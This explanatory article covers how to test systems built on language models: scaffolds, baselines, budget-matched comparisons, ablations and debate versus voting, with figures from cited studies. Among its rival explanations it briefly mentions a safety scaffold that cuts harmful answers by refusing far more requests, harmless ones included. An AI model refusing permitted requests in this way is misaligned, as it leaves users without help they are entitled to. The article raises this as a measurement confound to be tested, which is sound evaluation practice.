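# Testing systems built on a language model: baselines, small samples and alternative explanations

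## What is being claimed when a system built on a language model is called better or safer?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. Chatbots, coding assistants and research agents are all built on such a model, but few consist of the model alone. Developers surround the trained model, called the *base model*, with ordinary software and standing instructions, called the *scaffold*. The two together form a *wrapped system*, which is what people use and what researchers usually test. A scaffold may hold notes from earlier conversations, let the model search the web, set several copies of it to debate a question, or screen its answers for dangerous content. Each such addition is an *added mechanism*. In a typical report on an added mechanism, researchers test the system with it, find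 that the system scores higher or gives fewer harmful answers than the base model alone, and credit the mechanism.

Credit for a gain may go to the wrong part of the system. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that researchers rarely check directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the base model. Testers also lack settled methods. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in a January 2026 call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

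### A scaffold at work

For example, a scaffold might add a self-review step to a chatbot. When a user types a request, the scaffold's code puts the developer's standing instructions in front of it and sends the whole text to the base model. The model returns a draft answer, which the user does not see yet. The code then sends the same model the request and the draft, followed by a question about whether the answer would help someone cause harm, and searches the reply for a yes or a no. If it finds a no, it sends the draft to the user. If it finds a yes, it either calls the model again for a safer version or sends a stock refusal. The user sees only one prompt and one answer, although the model has run two or three times. The model itself has not changed.

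Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need longer scaffolds. The model writes a command such as "run the tests", and the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until a final answer appears. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that the number of tools the model could call ranged from 0 to 37. Eleven of the 13 combined several basic loops, such as think-act-observe and generate-test-repair. Small details can also matter. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, give the example of a model that writes a command with a stray comma. A strict scaffold records a failed action, while a lenient one repairs the command and continues.

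Many writers say *harness* or *wrapper* instead of *scaffold*, and the usage is loose enough that the company Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). *Harness* is the more confusing word because it can also mean the software that runs the test.

### From answers to a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. One attempt by one system at one prompt or task is a *run*. Code can score a run, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. A human reader can also do the scoring, or another language model, which is then called the *judge*. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the terms "trial" for a run and "model-based grader" for a judge. It also explains that testers make several runs at each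 task because outputs vary, and a system may succeed nine times in ten at one task and half the time at another. A score also needs a comparison, and the system that provides it is the *baseline*.

In an invented example, a developer gives 20 harmful requests to a base model on its own, and a judge marks 8 of the answers as harmful. The developer then adds the self-review step and gives the same 20 requests to the wrapped system. This time the judge marks 2 answers as harmful. The rate has fallen from 40% to 10%, and the developer announces that self-review makes the model safer.

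The model itself is as safe as it was, since nobody altered it. The number 2 measures the model and the scaffold together, as does every score of a wrapped system.

### One model, two scores

Two results from September 2026 show how much a model's score can depend on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on whether a system gets through the games and how few actions it needs compared with human players. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and keeps some of the games unpublished. On 3 September, the day OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the unpublished games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

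The harnesses differ in what the model receives at each move. Under the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for later use. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which replaces old material with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played without these features. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to interpret the game again at every turn.

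The two headline figures for Astra also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it responds. ARC Prize obtained the 62.7% at the highest setting and the 99.9% two steps lower, so a fair comparison uses figures from the same row of this table.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
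| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's testing policy bases each score on a single run, with no averaging, so the gap between 98.4% and 98.6% is not evidence of a real difference, and the dip at low effort may be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points or more in the same direction at all six settings. The higher-scoring Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, and on the games that both harnesses solved they used 49% fewer tokens, the short pieces of text in which a model reads and writes.

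TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in its headline by crediting only the scaffold. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction in July, its score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, and the published games are somewhat harder than the unpublished ones, but 38.3% is still far below 99.9%. Reaching 99.9% took both the newer model and the richer scaffold.

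In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) write a score as S(m, c, j), the score that model m receives inside scaffold c from scorer j. A leaderboard holds c and j fixed and presents the result as a property of m, even though it also depends on c and j. Their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, had a severe form of this problem. Its task is to collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. Two models from rival laboratories each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8, because the scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records. When the team made the models do those jobs and also checked the submissions against the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. ComtradeBench is an extreme case, but the team also found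 that changing only the scaffold moved one model's reward by up to 0.267 on a customer-service benchmark.

Tools and information outside the scaffold can also contribute. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* counts them as a separate factor, the "world", and audits public reports that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems. The reports lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings, such as a proof-checking program.

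### Three claims of rising strength

The developer's announcement about self-review could mean any of the following, and the evidence that each would need grows from line to line:

1. The wrapped system gave fewer harmful answers than the base model on this test.
2. The self-review step caused the difference.
3. The step would also reduce harmful answers to other requests, and in systems built on other base models.

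A claim about scores on one test only describes what happened on that test. It holds if both systems took the same test under the same conditions and the scores were counted correctly. Even claims this limited are sometimes wrong. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the 99.9% to the model without naming the harness beside the number, and much of the press then compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had printed the comparison itself, later pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large advance but smaller than the one reported.

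To say that self-review *caused* the difference is to say what would have happened without it. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers test tools and reusable instructions for agents, borrows the notation for this from causal statistics. Let μ₁(x) be the expected score at prompt x with the mechanism, that is, the average over very many runs. Let μ₀(x) be the expected score of the same system at the same prompt without the mechanism. Then

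effect = average over all prompts x of [ μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) ]

In the example, a harmful answer counts as 1 and any other answer as 0. The test gives 2/20 − 8/20 = −0.30, so the rate of harmful answers was 30 percentage points lower. This is at best an estimate, because the formula uses expected scores and one run per prompt gives what Zhang calls an "unbiased but very imprecise estimate" of them.

The harder condition is "the same system without the mechanism". The developer's baseline was the bare base model. If the scaffold also contained, say, new standing instructions about safety, then the measured difference has two parts:

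wrapped system − base model = (wrapped system − wrapped system without self-review) + (wrapped system without self-review − base model)

The effect of self-review is the first bracket alone, but it can't be calculated because the developer never ran the version that appears in both brackets. Similarly, the result for GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that the Provider Adapter as a package raised the score, but it doesn't show how much retained reasoning and compaction each contributed.

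Extra computation also complicates what "caused" means. A self-review step requires at least one more call to the model. When the question is whether to switch the step on, Zhang counts that extra computation as part of the step's effect. Whether self-review is the best use of a fixed budget is a different question and needs a different comparison.

Much confusion would disappear if authors stated exactly which effect they mean. Zhang recommends the scheme in ICH E9(R1), a clinical trial guideline, which requires them to specify five things: the population, the treatment, the outcome, the handling of events that interfere with the treatment, and the summary figure. In the example, the developer would have to specify which kind of harmful requests the 20 represent, the treatment (self-review switched on rather than off), the outcome (an answer the judge rules harmful), how to handle runs in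 which the review produces neither a yes nor a no, and the summary figure (the difference between two rates).

Even a sound causal result covers only the prompts and the base model that produced it. The Decoder, a news site, reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, inside a hand-built scaffold, scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game that the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold may well have caused the 97.1%, but the benefit did not carry over to the second game. With such cases in mind, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. General settings are more likely to help on other tasks, but only a test on those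 tasks can establish that they do.

How many of the three claims need to hold depends on the decision the reader is making. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between asking which model contributes more inside a fixed harness and asking which finished product works best. A company choosing between two finished products doesn't need to know what caused the difference between them, provided the test resembles its own use. A developer who wants to copy the self-review step into another system needs all three claims to hold.

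### Rival explanations

At least seven other factors could explain some or all of the drop from 8 to 2, or explain why the drop doesn't mean that self-review makes systems safer.

- More computation: the wrapped system calls the model two or three times for each request and the baseline calls it once, the kind of comparison that, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, argues for systems of several cooperating models, mixes up the mechanism with extra samples and extra computation.
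- Another component: something else in the scaffold, such as the standing instructions, did the work.
- Chance: outputs vary and 20 requests are few, so the gap may owe something to luck.
- Selected prompts: the developer may have chosen, knowingly or not, requests on which self-review happens to do well.
- Scoring: the judge may respond to the cautious tone of a reviewed answer and overlook the same dangerous content inside it.
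- Blanket refusal: the wrapped system may turn down far more requests of every kind, harmless ones included.
- A quirk of one base model: self-review may repair a weakness that this model has and others lack.

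## What should the system be compared with?

The base model alone is a weak baseline for a system that calls it two or three times per request, because it answers each request in one pass. Outputs vary from run to run, so even simple code can compare several attempts and discard bad answers. Some of the drop from 8 harmful answers to 2 may therefore come from the extra calls, regardless of the prompts the scaffold uses in them.

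Suppose the base model has a 40% chance of answering each of the 20 requests harmfully and refuses otherwise. The developer replaces self-review with three separate answers per request. If the code follows the majority, the chance of a harmful answer falls to 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 35%, which is about 7 requests in 20. If the code refuses whenever any of the three answers is a refusal, the chance falls to 0.4³, or 6.4%. That is about 1 request in 20, slightly better than the result with self-review, although no answer is reviewed.

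The assumption behind this calculation may be wrong. If the model always answers the same 8 requests harmfully and always refuses the other 12, drawing three responses to each request changes nothing. The any-refusal rule would probably also turn away more harmless requests. But the developer can't know how much of the drop comes from the extra calls without running a *budget-matched baseline*, which is allowed the same amount of some stated resource, such as tokens, model calls or money, as the wrapped system.

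### Simple baselines that are hard to beat

The demand that tests of agents control for cost comes largely from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*. They re-ran three well-known coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents were LDB, which runs a failed program step by step to find the bug; Reflexion, which writes a comment on why its last attempt failed before trying again; and LATS, which searches through many alternative solutions. A system may use each problem's example tests while it works, but it is scored on other tests.

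The team's own baselines were very simple. "Retry" calls the model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The table gives averages over five runs, all with the April 2024 version of GPT-4.

| System | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one pass | 89.6% | $1.93 |
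| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB scores 3.7 points higher than one pass of GPT-4 but only 0.1 points higher than warming, which is well within the noise, and it costs more than twice as much as warming. A reader who saw only the first comparison would naturally credit LDB's debugging for the gain. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent design with these retry baselines on HumanEval. They left open whether debugging and reflection help on programming tasks harder than HumanEval, which is easy by today's standards.

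Retrying needs a signal that an attempt has failed, and many tasks have none. For questions with short answers, the usual substitute is a majority vote, or *self-consistency*, in which the code samples several independent answers and returns the most common one. On a yes-or-no question, a vote raises accuracy if each answer is right more than half the time and lowers it if each is right less often than that. Voting is harder with free text, because two essays almost never match word for word. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, whose *PACE* is the source of much of the method below, recommends adding a call for free text in which the model reads all the samples and selects or combines them.

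Developers should also improve the plain prompt before using it as a baseline. In a second experiment, Kapoor and colleagues measured how often a system retrieved every Wikipedia document needed to answer a question. With a bare task description, Llama-3-70B succeeded on 44.8% of questions. Instructions on how to format the search queries raised this to 52.7%, and well-chosen worked examples raised it to 62.2%. A developer who compared a new mechanism with the bare task description could have credited the mechanism with a 17-point gain that a better prompt would also have produced. But the formatting instructions lowered GPT-3.5's score from 43.6% to 37.7%, so developers have to test prompts on the model they are using.

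Longer thinking also has mixed results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) told a single model to list the ambiguities in a question, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. With up to 2,000 tokens for thinking, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 33.4% to 36.9% on one set of questions and lowered Qwen3-30B's from 27.1% to 23.9%.

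The baseline also needs the same tools. If the wrapped system can search the web or run a program's tests, every *arm* of the study (each version being compared) should be able to do so too. One published result that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed shows a lead of 96.5% to 57.0%, but the two sides had different tools. The tools, rather than cooperation between models, may explain such a lead. In the self-review example, the baseline should keep any new safety instructions or word filter from the scaffold, so that only the review step differs.

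### Equal tuning

A developer who has spent a month on a wrapped system has usually tried many versions of it, while the baseline often gets one prompt written in an afternoon. Even if the added mechanism does nothing, the best of twenty versions will look good by chance on the test prompts used to pick it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated developers choosing among multi-agent designs that were, by construction, no better than the baseline. Each developer chose the design that did best on 100 questions, and another 250 were kept separate for the test. With one candidate design, the gain on the 100 questions overstated the gain on the 250 by 0.3 points on average. With five candidates the overstatement was 3.9 points, and with twenty it was 6.9. In the twenty-candidate simulations, an evaluation that ignored the search certified a false gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for one that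 kept search and test separate. With twenty candidates, the search and final test together used 5.8 times as many tokens as the final test alone.

Separate test questions remove the false gain but don't make the comparison fair, because twenty attempts may also produce a version that really is better. A developer who rewrote the review question a dozen times should also rewrite the plain prompt a dozen times, using the same practice requests, and report both counts.

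### Six resources and a directional rule

"The same budget" is ambiguous because a system can use as much of one resource as another system but more of a second resource. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to record six resources separately and never add them up. The framework was designed for systems of several cooperating models, but its accounting also applies to a self-review step.

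| Resource | What it counts | What self-review does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Reasoning text the model writes before it answers | Adds any reasoning in the review |
| Total tokens | All text read and written, in every call | Adds a second reading of the request and the draft |
| Money | The price of the calls | Rises with the tokens |
| Latency | The time until an answer arrives | Makes the user wait for two or three calls in a row |
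| Independent samples | Separate attempts that don't see one another | Leaves it at one, since the review reads the draft |
| Tool and verifier calls | Use of outside programs such as search engines and test suites | Adds none, since the model reviews itself |

No baseline can equal a different kind of system on all six. Researchers therefore declare, before they see any results, which resources the comparison will match. The framework then applies a rule that depends on the direction of the mismatch:

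- A gain counts only against a baseline that used *at least as much* of every declared resource.
- Any baseline that used *no more* of every declared resource, and did as well or better, rules the gain out.

A comparison is inconclusive if the system beats a baseline with a smaller budget or loses to one with a larger budget, because the difference in budget may explain the result. Under this rule, researchers don't need a baseline with exactly the same budget, which they would rarely find.

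Suppose that in the self-review example a request is 100 tokens long, an answer is 300, and the review question and the rewriting instruction are 50 each. The draft uses 400 total tokens and the review about 450, so a request that passes review uses about 850. A rewrite adds another 750, for about 1,600 in all. Two independent answers use 800 tokens and five use 2,000. If two answers combined by the any-refusal rule left only 2 harmful answers in 20, self-review's 2 would not be a gain over a baseline that uses 800 tokens. If five answers left 5 harmful ones, self-review's 2 would be a gain over that baseline, unless the difference was due to chance.

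Beating a baseline shows only that the system is better than that baseline. Another method may still get better results from the same number of tokens. Ruling out a gain is easier, because one low-compute baseline that performs as well as the system is enough.

### How many samples does a debate cost?

Many multi-agent systems use *debate*, in which several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers who want a stronger baseline than one pass often take a vote over as many samples as there are debaters. Comparing five debaters with a vote over five samples is unfair, because the debaters each answer more than once and also read a lot of text.

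Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the fair number of samples. In the derivation, K agents debate for T rounds, the prompt is c tokens long and each answer is ℓ tokens long, so one sample uses c + ℓ tokens.

1. Every agent reads the prompt and writes an answer in every round. That makes KT calls, which cost KT(c + ℓ).
2. In every round after the first, each of the K agents also reads the latest answers of the other K − 1. That adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ.
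3. Dividing the sum by the cost of one sample, and writing r for ℓ/(c + ℓ), the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes itself, gives the number of samples that cost as much as the debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 samples. If the prompt and each answer are 300 tokens long, one sample uses 600 tokens and the first round uses 5 × 600 = 3,000. In the second round, each agent reads the prompt and four answers and writes a new one, which takes 1,800 tokens per agent and 9,000 in all. The total of 12,000 tokens is also equivalent to 20 samples. A vote over five samples would use a quarter as many tokens as the debate.

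A third round raises the number to 35. The formula assumes that agents read only the previous round's answers. If they reread the whole conversation each time, the amount they read grows with the square of the number of rounds, and the matching sample count grows with it.

Methods that use the same number of tokens can also differ in price. When Kapoor's team tested GPT-4, it cost $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, the two-round debate, which is mostly reading, costs 18 cents per question. Fifteen samples cost the same, and 20 cost 24 cents. Researchers who declare both tokens and money would have to compare the debate with at least 20 samples to credit it with a gain, and with at most 15 to rule one out.

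### Published gains against a stronger baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the framework to the published tables of nine studies of multi-agent systems, covering 516 distinct configurations. Five of the studies compared the same systems with both a *greedy* pass, in which the model answers once and always picks the most likely next token, and a sampled baseline, such as a vote. These five studies supply 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the greedy pass in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline.

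Most of the 53 lost leads were small to begin with. Only 15 had exceeded the usual margin of error, assuming two systems' errors are as strongly correlated as the audit supposed. Applying a proper margin of error would therefore often have removed the same claims as using a better baseline.

In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, five-agent debate scored on average 4.5 points above a single run and 3.1 points below a vote over five samples. Those samples were the debaters' first-round answers, so the vote used less of every resource than the debate, and the rule clearly applies. Over all 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the baseline was more accurate by an average of 4.2 points.

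That average doesn't represent the field. The first five studies were added without a search protocol, the whole collection was assembled for a purpose, and six of the nine studies are sceptical audits. The average system in the collection was 3.2 points behind even a greedy pass, which is hardly typical of papers that announce a new method. One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and without it the 4.2-point difference falls to 2.9. In the only two studies that enforced a shared budget, the difference was 1.2 points.

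The audit shows that the choice of baseline can reverse a result. A method by Ke and colleagues was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points behind in the audit. The audit doesn't establish how often cooperation between models helps.

### A test on one small model

The same preprint compares debate with voting on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with openly available weights. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds, while the vote used up to 16 independent samples.

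| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy pass | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate, five copies, three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Mixture of agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |

Plain sampling with a vote (second row) adds 17 points over the first row, and debate (third row) adds 16 while using more tokens. A paper that omitted the second row could credit debate with the whole 16-point gain. Debate scored 1.5 points lower than the vote, with a 95% interval for the difference from −6.5 to +3.5, so the result is compatible with a small advantage for debate but not one near 16 points. Mixture of agents, in which copies of the model read and combine earlier answers in layers, did clearly worse than a vote at equal cost, by 7.2 points.

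Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also calculated what would have happened if the debaters had stopped after their first answers and voted. They would have used 78% fewer tokens, and accuracy would have been 0.8 points lower, give or take about 4 points. Anyone who has run a debate can make this comparison without running the model again, because the first-round answers are already in the logs.

Every copy read the same question in this test, so they all had the same information. In a second task, which split the evidence among five copies, debate got 18.2% of the questions right, against 1.0% for a vote that used nearly the same number of tokens. Communication seems to matter more when the copies hold different facts, but guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, and one greedy pass with all the evidence scored 92.5%. A system can therefore beat its budget-matched baseline and still be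 useless. Results from an 8-billion-parameter model may also not hold for much stronger models.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela held a different resource fixed. They capped thinking tokens, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, and did not count prompts or final answers. A single model could use all the tokens in one call, while a multi-agent system had to divide them among its agents. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts together. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. A judge compared each answer with the correct one.

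They tried five multi-agent designs. In the "sequential" design, which most closely resembles a single model, a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry them out in turn, and a final model call assembles the answer. In the "ensemble", workers answer separately and a judge picks one answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and both datasets.

| Thinking-token cap | Single model | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
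|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At the smallest budget, 100 tokens, debate beat the single model by 8 points. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because neither system can produce useful reasoning in so few tokens. The single model has the best average at every tested budget from 500 tokens up. Its lead over debate is 3 points at 1,000 tokens and about half a point at 10,000, so "outperform" in the paper's title fits the middle budgets better than the large ones. The results also vary by model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate was often the best design.

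The budgets were caps, so systems could use fewer tokens than they were allowed. According to the paper, the single model used far fewer thinking tokens than the multi-agent systems. On MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 217 and 286 thinking tokens alone and between 483 and 565 in the sequential design, depending on which system answered the question correctly. Google's interface reports these counts only approximately, but a difference in this direction strengthens the argument, because if a single model does as well with fewer tokens, the extra agents did not improve the result.

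The authors also offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model has in front of it, and M the messages that agents pass on. Since the agents write M from C, a theorem known as the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer, but they can't add any. The proof needs only one idea. Whoever holds C could write the same messages and then do whatever their reader would have done, so the best possible guess from C is at least as good as the best possible guess from M.

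This is a statement about ideal readers. Real models overlook things in long texts, and they do better after working through a problem in writing, even though what they write adds no information to the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who proves a similar result, stresses that it doesn't show whether debate or voting scores higher for the same number of tokens, a question only experiments can settle.

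Tran and Kiela say their argument requires the single model to make full use of its context. To see what happens when it doesn't, they damaged the context in tests of Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single model stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, but the sequential design was clearly better at 70%. The same reversal occurred when they masked tokens, but not when they deleted them or added irrelevant sentences. Dividing up the work thus seems to help most when misleading or corrupted text leads a single line of reasoning into error, which can easily happen to an agent reading messy documents.

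### Where several agents help

The questions in these experiments need no outside tools. By contrast, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that browse, code and plan. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the tools and task prompts the same throughout. They tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

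The largest gain came on Finance-Agent, a set of tasks for a junior financial analyst. A single agent had an average success rate of 34.9%, and a team with a coordinator had 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. The work divides naturally, with one agent reading news and regulation, another reading company filings, a third looking at operations, and the coordinator combining their findings. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the four kinds of team between 17.0% and 34.6%. The single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The teams assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, which required messages but didn't help with the task.

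Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. That threshold comes from a statistical model that accounts for only 37% of the variation in configurations not used to fit it, and their data contain exceptions. On Workbench, a set of office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9% and one kind of team scored 66.4%. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration.

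The team gave single agents and groups the same maximum number of iterations. It also reports at one point that total tokens were matched, but elsewhere that the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. If the second statement is right, the directional rule has different implications for the two headline results. On PlanCraft, the single agent did better with fewer tokens, which rules out a gain from teamwork. On Finance-Agent, it did worse with fewer tokens, so the groups' 81% gain can't be credited to coordination, because the extra tokens might explain it.

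Agents that worked in parallel without communicating, and whose findings the software joined together, scored 57% higher than the single agent on Finance-Agent. Much of the benefit of using several agents may therefore come from searching more widely. A single agent with a larger token budget might search more widely too, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that baseline.

### Does a buyer need any of this?

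A hospital choosing a chatbot can reasonably say that it doesn't care where the safety comes from, as long as the claim is only that the wrapped system gave fewer harmful answers. Kapoor and colleagues separate the researcher's purpose from the buyer's. Researchers want to know which change caused an improvement, so they should hold computation constant and can ignore prices, which change from month to month. Buyers should look at the current price, not a proxy for it. Mistral, for example, had promoted its Mixtral 8x7B model with a chart of accuracy against active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses for each token. The chart made Mixtral appear to cost about as much to run as Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for it.

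Even so, a buyer should ask for a comparison with the best alternative at the same price, not only with the bare model. A buyer who saw only that LATS outperforms GPT-3.5 on HumanEval might have paid $134.50 for a result that a few retries of GPT-4 beat for $2.51.

The objection fails for the claim that self-review *caused* the improvement, and buyers rely on that claim more often than they may notice. A hospital relies on it when it pays extra for a self-review option, requires the step in contracts with other vendors, or assumes that the step will keep protecting patients after the vendor replaces the base model. If three plain draws and a cautious rule would have produced the same improvement, the hospital has based all of those decisions on the wrong part of the system.

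## Which part of the added mechanism did the work?

Even if self-review beats plain sampling on an equal budget, that result doesn't show which part of self-review helped. The scaffold has several parts: a second call, the model's own draft in the prompt, a question about harm, and the replacement of flagged drafts with a rewrite or a stock refusal. Any of these could explain why the count of harmful answers fell from 8 to 2. A developer who doesn't know which part matters will either copy everything, including parts that use tokens without helping, or copy a few parts and perhaps leave out the one that worked.

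An *ablation* removes one part of a system and keeps everything else. For the self-review scaffold, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. List everything the scaffold adds to the base model, down to the wording of the standing instructions.
2. Switch off one item and leave the rest alone, including the model's settings.
3. Give both versions the same requests.
4. Take the difference as what that item contributes to this system while the other items are in place.

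The second step often goes wrong because parts depend on one another. Suppose the developer deletes the question about harm but keeps the code that looks for a yes or a no. The code now finds neither, so the result depends on how it handles that case. If it refuses whenever it can't read a review, the ablated system will refuse every time and look extremely safe.

### Debate without the conversation

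Debate among copies of a model is easy to ablate, because taking the final vote on the agents' first answers removes only the conversation. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with such a vote, using five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. It tested each model on seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine, for 14 pairs of model and benchmark.

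| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 67.0% |
| Five agents, vote on first answers | 74.7% |
| Five agents, two rounds of debate, then a vote | 71.5% |

Debate therefore leads a single run by the 7.6 points (before rounding) gained from asking five agents and voting, minus the 3.1 points lost by letting them debate.

Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 pairs, though never by more than 2.7 points. About half of the average loss comes from Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99.0% and debate 76.0%. Without that pair, the average loss is 1.6 points. In these tests, conversation thus added little and occasionally lowered scores substantially.

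Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the vote scored 94.3% and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%. In another test, they gave agents running on the smaller Qwen model different personas. On the medical questions, with personas such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored slightly higher than the vote, at 84.2% to 82.4%. On GSM8K, where the personas included a mathematician and a lawyer, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

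### Why talking may not help on average

The same paper offers a mathematical explanation. It treats an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, like balls of different colours in an urn. The chance that the agent gives a certain answer is the share of balls in that answer's colour. When the agent reads another agent's answer, it adds one ball of the matching colour.

Take an agent with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, which therefore answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads one answer from an identical copy. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the share of right balls rises to 7/11. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the share falls to 6/11. The expected share afterwards is

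0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 6.6/11 = 0.6

which is where the agent started. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*: it may rise or fall at each step, but its expected next value always equals its present value. A particular debate may end well or badly, but on average an agent is no more accurate after it than before. When Choi and colleagues plotted the mean accuracy of the five agents round by round, the lines were almost flat.

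Debate can do worse than a vote even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, at least three of them are right 94% of the time. If debate brings all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, that answer is right only 80% of the time. Debate seems to produce such agreement. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, the debaters ended unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, while five independent answers were unanimous and wrong on 2.4%.

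The theorem assumes that the average belief of the agents whose answers one agent reads equals that agent's own belief. This holds at the start if all the agents are copies of one model with the same prompt and each reads all the others. The urn model also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them, so it leaves out what debate is supposed to provide, a chance for the better argument to win. The flat lines are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. They indicate that these small models did not favour right answers much when they revised.

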